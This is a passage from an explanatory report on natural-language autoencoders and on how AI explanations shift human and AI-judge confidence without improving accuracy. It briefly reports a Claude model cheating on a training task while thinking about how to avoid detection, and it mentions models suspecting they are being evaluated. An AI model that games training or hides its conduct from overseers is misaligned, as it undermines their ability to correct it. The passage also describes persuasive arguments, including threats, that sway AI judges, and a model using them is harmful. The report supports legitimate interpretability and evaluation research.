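| Apertus-v1.5-8B | not available | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's texts were about as useful as the standard ones for answering questions about the source, but the source still didn't support most of their claims. Some of those claims could be true, because the measure also counts a claim as unsupported when the source neither confirms nor contradicts it. A language model made all these judgements. Lek and colleagues note that better support from the source would not show that a text describes the mechanism of the model being explained.

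A more direct approach is to reward true claims. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a LessWrong post about one Qwen model, reports that adding a fact-checking reward reduced false names without harming reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing used a language model to reward accurate claims and penalise false ones, but doing this throughout training made the texts vague. For a notice about a Korean language event that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the standard NLA named two wrong universities, UC Berkeley and Loyola. The NLA with the extra reward described only an academic event in a "likely university setting".

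Using the reward only in a short final phase made claims about the text more accurate, with much less vagueness. But the judge was instructed not to credit or penalize claims about the model's inner state, because it couldn't check them. The improvement therefore doesn't show that an NLA became more accurate about what the model was thinking.

Longer training isn't a reliable remedy either. All of Bazzani and Mossing's measures improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the texts became worse at revealing the period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving.

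### The paper and the announcement

Anthropic published the technical paper and a public announcement on the same day. The announcement's subtitle is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", and its wording is often stronger than the paper's:

| Subject | Technical paper | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|
| What activations contain | Information about a model's computations | "Claude's thoughts" |
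| How to read an NLA text | As a source of themes and hypotheses to check | The method "does speak for itself" |
| Test awareness | A relative measure that does not show how often the model believes it is in a test | Claude "is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems", as NLAs indicate |

The last difference matters most because the 26% depends on a decision, which the paper describes as arbitrary, to examine 50 tokens and count a response if any one of them suggested a test. Examining more tokens could only raise the figure for the same responses. The figure is useful for comparing tests with ordinary conversations, but a reader of the announcement could easily mistake it for a measure of how often Claude knows it is in a test.

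Šekrst and Geld are broadly right that the paper is careful and the announcement is not, but they overstate the contrast. The paper's abstract also refers to cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated. In the announcement, Anthropic warns that NLA texts can be wrong and that their claims about internal reasoning are harder to verify than their claims about the input. It also says it looks for independent evidence before fully trusting the texts.

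Human-like language can mislead readers whether it improves or worsens their opinion of a model. Comparing activations with neural activity and calling them thoughts makes the model look more human, which can make readers think better of it. The announcement also describes Claude Mythos Preview cheating on a training task and "internally thinking about how to avoid detection", which makes its conduct look worse.

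Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read about a model's "true thoughts" will treat an NLA text as testimony, or an omission from it as proof of innocence. Omissions are especially weak evidence because each NLA for the Claude models reads a single layer and writes up to about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes translating a whole transcript impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. In the blackmail test, Claude sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test, but the 50-token samples detected this suspicion less often than simply reading the transcripts did.

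## Confidence that rises without correctness

A regulator who treats an NLA text as testimony lets it change what they believe about a model. Studies of how explanations affect readers have mostly used the ordinary explanations that chatbots write. In these studies, readers often become more confident without becoming more accurate, though there are important exceptions.

An explanation can raise a reader's confidence in a model's decision and also their confidence that they understand the model. A loan officer who reads that Ruth's debts come to 46% of her income may become surer that the bank should decline Ruth's application. The officer may also become surer that he understands the model and knows how it would treat the next applicant. Checking the 46% against Ruth's file can justify only his confidence in the decision.

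### Relying on answers and telling right from wrong

Reliance is how often a person follows a model's answers, whether they are right or wrong. It can rise while the person gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a reader judges 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, with and without explanations:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Correct judgements |
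|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| With explanations | 75 | 55 | 20 | 120 of 200 (60%) |

Her reliance rises from 50% to 65%. But she accepts 15 more wrong answers as well as 15 more right ones, so she is still correct 60% of the time.

This calculation depends on how often the model is right. If it were right 90% of the time, the same acceptance rates would raise her accuracy from 60% to 72%, even though she would be no better at spotting errors. She could reach 90% by accepting everything. Researchers therefore often choose questions so that the model is wrong 40% or 50% of the time, and they report results separately for its right and wrong answers. Such experiments show how people respond to a model's errors, but not how often they would encounter errors in everyday use.

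### Confidence in understanding the model

The most direct evidence on whether explanations help people understand a model comes from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, published in January 2026. The researchers showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

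The effect of explanations on people's predictions depended on how the researchers had altered the question, although the abstract says that explanations "consistently improve" predictions. Accuracy rose by 6 percentage points when the researchers had added background facts, did not change for questions written by Llama 3.3, and fell by 2 points for questions written by GPT-3.5. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing a question a second time, since no group saw the questions twice without getting an explanation.

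The volunteers' written reasons suggest when explanations help. One volunteer read in an explanation that free school lunches go to eligible students, and used that condition to predict GPT-4's next answer. In another case, a volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous because it had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The researchers cite this as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues found larger gains in prediction, but their observers were language models.

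People's sense of understanding can also depend on the wrong features of an explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and asked whether the accompanying text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the after-the-fact arguments written by a different model, but for only 56.5% of R1's own reasoning traces. R1 had written those traces before answering, though they may not be faithful either.

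Many people assume that a chatbot's supporting details describe how it reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine treated its responses as at least somewhat faithful accounts of its process, some because the responses cited sources and others because they went step by step. Three, all of whom knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this interpretation.

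### Confidence in the model's answers

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They asked 27 students to solve visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. For each puzzle, the students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then either a written explanation or a heatmap of the picture. They could change their answer after each step.

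Seeing the AI's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37.0% on their own to 49.8%, but their confidence barely changed (3.66 and 3.61 out of 5). The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 without improving their accuracy, which slipped to 48.8%, a drop well within chance.

Longer explanations can also raise confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. In one set of experiments with 179 people, the researchers varied how long the explanation was and how sure it sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had a median of 24 to 34. A third type gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

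People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Readers scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

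The models' ordinary explanations conveyed less about whether an answer was correct than the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers. When Steyvers and colleagues used those probabilities to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, the AUC was about 0.75 to 0.78. For people who read the explanations, it was only about 0.59 to 0.60.

### What explanations do to reliance

Kim and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after seeing a response from an AI that was right half the time. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, and varied whether the AI's response included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

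| What accompanied the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed more often with the AI's wrong answers than with its right ones, because the researchers had picked facts that sound false. Explanations increased agreement with both. On a seven-point scale, they also raised confidence by similar amounts, from 4.55 to 5.26 when the AI was right and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong.

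Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. The results in their table are slightly more favorable to explanations than this suggests, since agreement rose by 11 points for right answers and 4.6 for wrong ones. Averaged across the two cases, people's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.7%. But the researchers did not report a significant difference between the two increases in agreement, so explanations may not have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

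Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found that people followed a model's predictions more often when they saw explanations, but their accuracy did not reliably change. The 320 participants predicted whether a person earned above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw the facts of the case and GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The increase in reliance was statistically significant only for the neutral explanations.

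GPT-4o was right on roughly 70% of these cases, so following it more often should have raised people's accuracy even if they got no better at spotting its errors. Accuracy didn't rise, and a further analysis suggests why. Without explanations, people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. When explanations were added, people relied on the model more, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, so they may have become worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it needs repeating.

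### "Persuasive but not informative"

Palod and colleagues describe reasoning traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative" in the abstract of their May 2026 paper. They gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from DeepSeek R1. Five groups of 25 people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and received a bonus for every correct judgement. The groups differed in what they saw besides the answer.

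| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

These figures do not support the description "not informative". One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by only 3.8. Full traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points without increasing acceptance of wrong ones. In the table, people given either summaries or two-sided arguments accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the baseline group, although Palod and colleagues say this happened only with two-sided arguments.

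Their measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, supports the same conclusion. It was 47.3% for people who saw no explanation, 43.9% for those who saw one-sided arguments, and 40.9% for those who saw two-sided ones. The researchers attribute the 47.3% figure to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer on its own. If so, the explanations gave participants some useful information.

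The study is also too small to establish the opposite claim. Each group made only 200 judgements, so chance could easily produce a 5-point difference in accuracy, and the paper reports no significance tests. The results are consistent with explanations having either a modest benefit or no benefit.

### The LSAT experiment

The strongest evidence that explanations can help is another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, from April 2026. They gave 80 students, in four groups of 20, ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the questions correctly and four incorrectly.

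| What accompanied the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, students accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They also scored higher than ChatGPT-5's own 60%, and no other group did. The gain of 24 points is too large to dismiss as chance, even with such small groups. However, the paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, so one of them is probably a copying mistake. The students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

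The same team got a different result in an earlier study of visual puzzles with 100 students. Students who saw written explanations agreed with 84.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones, the lowest correction rate of any group with AI help. The differences between those groups were not statistically significant, and explanations didn't improve accuracy beyond showing the AI's answer alone.

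One plausible reason for the contrast is that readers can check an explanation of an LSAT question against the text, which contains everything they need to notice a misstatement. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, they have to translate words back into shapes and positions. Kim's participants could not check a claim about Brazil's population without outside information.

Palod's results partly fit this account. On problems that participants thought they might solve with more time, they were 61.0% accurate with one-sided arguments and 47.4% accurate with the answer alone. On problems they had no idea how to solve, the figures were 51.2% and 46.7%. But full traces helped about as much on both kinds of problem (61.7% and 58.9% accuracy), which checkability doesn't explain. These subgroups are small, and participants sorted the problems themselves.

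For the LSAT questions, Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on every option, so students could compare the case for each. For the visual puzzles, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain only the answer it chose. The two studies therefore differed in the model and the kind of explanation as well as the task, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these differences.

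A cleaner experiment would use the same LSAT questions throughout. Some readers would see an explanation of only the chosen answer, and others would see one for every option. Half of each group would lose access to the passage before reading the explanation. If the benefit disappeared without the passage, it probably came from readers checking the explanation against the passage.

Marusich and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a language model's help made people about 10% more accurate on LSAT questions, but they still did slightly worse than the model alone.

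### Why explanations convince people

One possible mechanism is the illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. In their studies, people gave high ratings to their own understanding of everyday devices such as zips and locks, then lowered those ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. A loan officer could likewise feel that she understands a model until she has to predict its next decision.

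None of the experiments on language models in this section tests this illusion directly. The one in which 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers comes closest, but they rated their confidence before making each prediction and writing down their reasons. A proper test would need a second rating afterwards, and a lower one would show that the volunteers had overestimated their understanding.

Fluency may also raise confidence, because people may take a text that is easy to read and sounds expert to be right. Kim and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people found explanations compelling even when the explanations had little content or experts judged the content irrelevant. Surface features such as fluency mattered more when people had little time or knowledge.

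Kim's data contain some sign of shallow reading. When the AI was right and gave no sources, adding an explanation increased the average time on a question by only about two seconds. The paragraph about Brazil would take perhaps 20 seconds to read carefully. Participants must have skimmed the explanations or spent less time thinking about the questions for themselves.

This doesn't show that fluent wording caused the extra reliance, because the explanations also contained reasons. To isolate fluency, researchers would need to keep the reasons the same and vary only how fluently they are worded. Marusich and colleagues varied the style, but the most persuasive wording did not increase reliance more than the neutral wording. People may have distrusted it because the extreme versions used exaggerated and manipulative language.

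The evidence for length is better, because Steyvers and colleagues varied it deliberately and found that people were more confident when explanations were longer. Longer explanations offer more reasons, so readers might be responding to those as well as to length. The researchers suggest that training may encourage long explanations. Developers often train models on people's choices between responses, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones.

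Researchers can encourage the same problem when they judge explanations by readers' impressions. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, had 166 people compare highlighted words with a language model's written explanations of suspected fake reviews. They count higher ratings for persuasiveness and perceived trust among the advantages of the written explanations. Those ratings help show what people like, but an explanation that makes people accept a wrong answer could score just as well.

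### AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models' answers, both in tests and in training. Explanations can sway these judges too. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that can interpret images. Each judge saw a picture, a question and a proposed answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The researchers kept the picture, question and answer the same and changed only the accompanying explanation.

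Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. When the answer came with a plain justification, they rejected only 29.7%. They also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. Their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, so most of the change isn't visible in that figure alone.

To separate willingness to accept from the ability to discriminate, the researchers used signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for this purpose. If *W* is the share of wrong answers a judge rejects and *R* is the share of right answers it rejects, then

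discrimination *d′* = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*)

criterion *c* = ½ [*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)],

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means that the judge accepts answers more readily. For the average rates above, *d′* goes from 0.54 to 0.61 and *c* from −0.46 to −0.84. Across the individual judges, the fall in *c* was clear, but the small rise in *d′* could be due to chance.

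Cai and colleagues also tried arguments that used 41 persuasion techniques, including threats. These made AI judges less likely to reject wrong answers, by about as much as a plain justification did. Explanations with no specific content made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations borrowed from other questions made them much stricter. The effect on AI judges therefore seems to depend on relevant reasons for the answer, not just on having an explanation. People may differ, given the older findings about explanations with little content.

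Judges could be misled even about questions they could answer. On easy questions, they gave the right answer 93.2% of the time when asked directly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers that came without an explanation, but only 77% of those that came with a persuasive argument.

Two of the 14 judges were exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 67.7% when they came with a plain one. GPT-5.6 Luna improved from 28.1% to 38.5%, though it became more accepting on a separate set of images. The open models, which developers can download, were affected most, so the average overstates the problem for some of the commercial ones.

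### Remedies for readers

Palod's two-sided explanations are promising. People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group. Their overall accuracy was no higher than that of people who saw a full reasoning trace, but accepting fewer wrong answers matters most when an error could do serious harm. The study had only 25 people per group, so the result needs testing in a larger one. The LSAT result is similarly encouraging because its explanations covered the alternatives as well as the model's choice.

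The evidence that sources help is stronger. In Kim's experiment, adding links raised agreement with the AI's right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and reduced agreement with its wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open them. This difference may exist because more careful people were more likely to click.

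However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and sources raised people's confidence even when the AI was wrong. Adding an explanation undid much of the benefit of sources: agreement with wrong answers rose from 68.2% with sources alone to 76.9% with sources and an explanation. All the links were real and relevant. Invented or irrelevant links could make a response look more trustworthy without helping readers catch its errors.

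People also agreed with fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it didn't (83.3%). In one of Kim's wrong responses, for example, the AI answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

Only three of the twelve wrong responses contained a contradiction, and because the researchers had not planted these contradictions, the questions involved may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the right responses contained one, so we don't know whether contradictions would also make people reject right answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, but this would not help with an explanation that is consistent but wrong.

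A model can also state how sure it is. When Steyvers and colleagues selected existing responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because knowing that a model is unsure doesn't supply the correct answer. The researchers only simulated this remedy, so it still needs to be tested with a system that adjusts its wording as it responds.

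The words a model uses to express confidence have to match how readers interpret them, which varies between languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, found that bilingual people were more likely to rely on an answer that expressed doubt when it was in Japanese than when it was in English. They also found that, across five languages, about 15% of the answers GPT-4o expressed with strong certainty were wrong.

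Numerical probabilities have the same weakness. In the LSAT experiment, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and students who saw its probabilities did no better than those who saw only its answer.

Cai and colleagues tried telling AI judges to decide conservatively or to solve the question before judging. On average, both instructions made judges reject more of the wrong answers that came with persuasive arguments, but the effects varied widely. Telling judges to be conservative raised the rejection rate by 22.7 points for one model and lowered it by 1 point for another, so developers would have to test each judge separately.

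All these remedies help readers judge answers, but the experiments did not test whether they help readers understand the model. For example, a link to Ruth's file could confirm her debts but would not show that the model had relied on her postcode.
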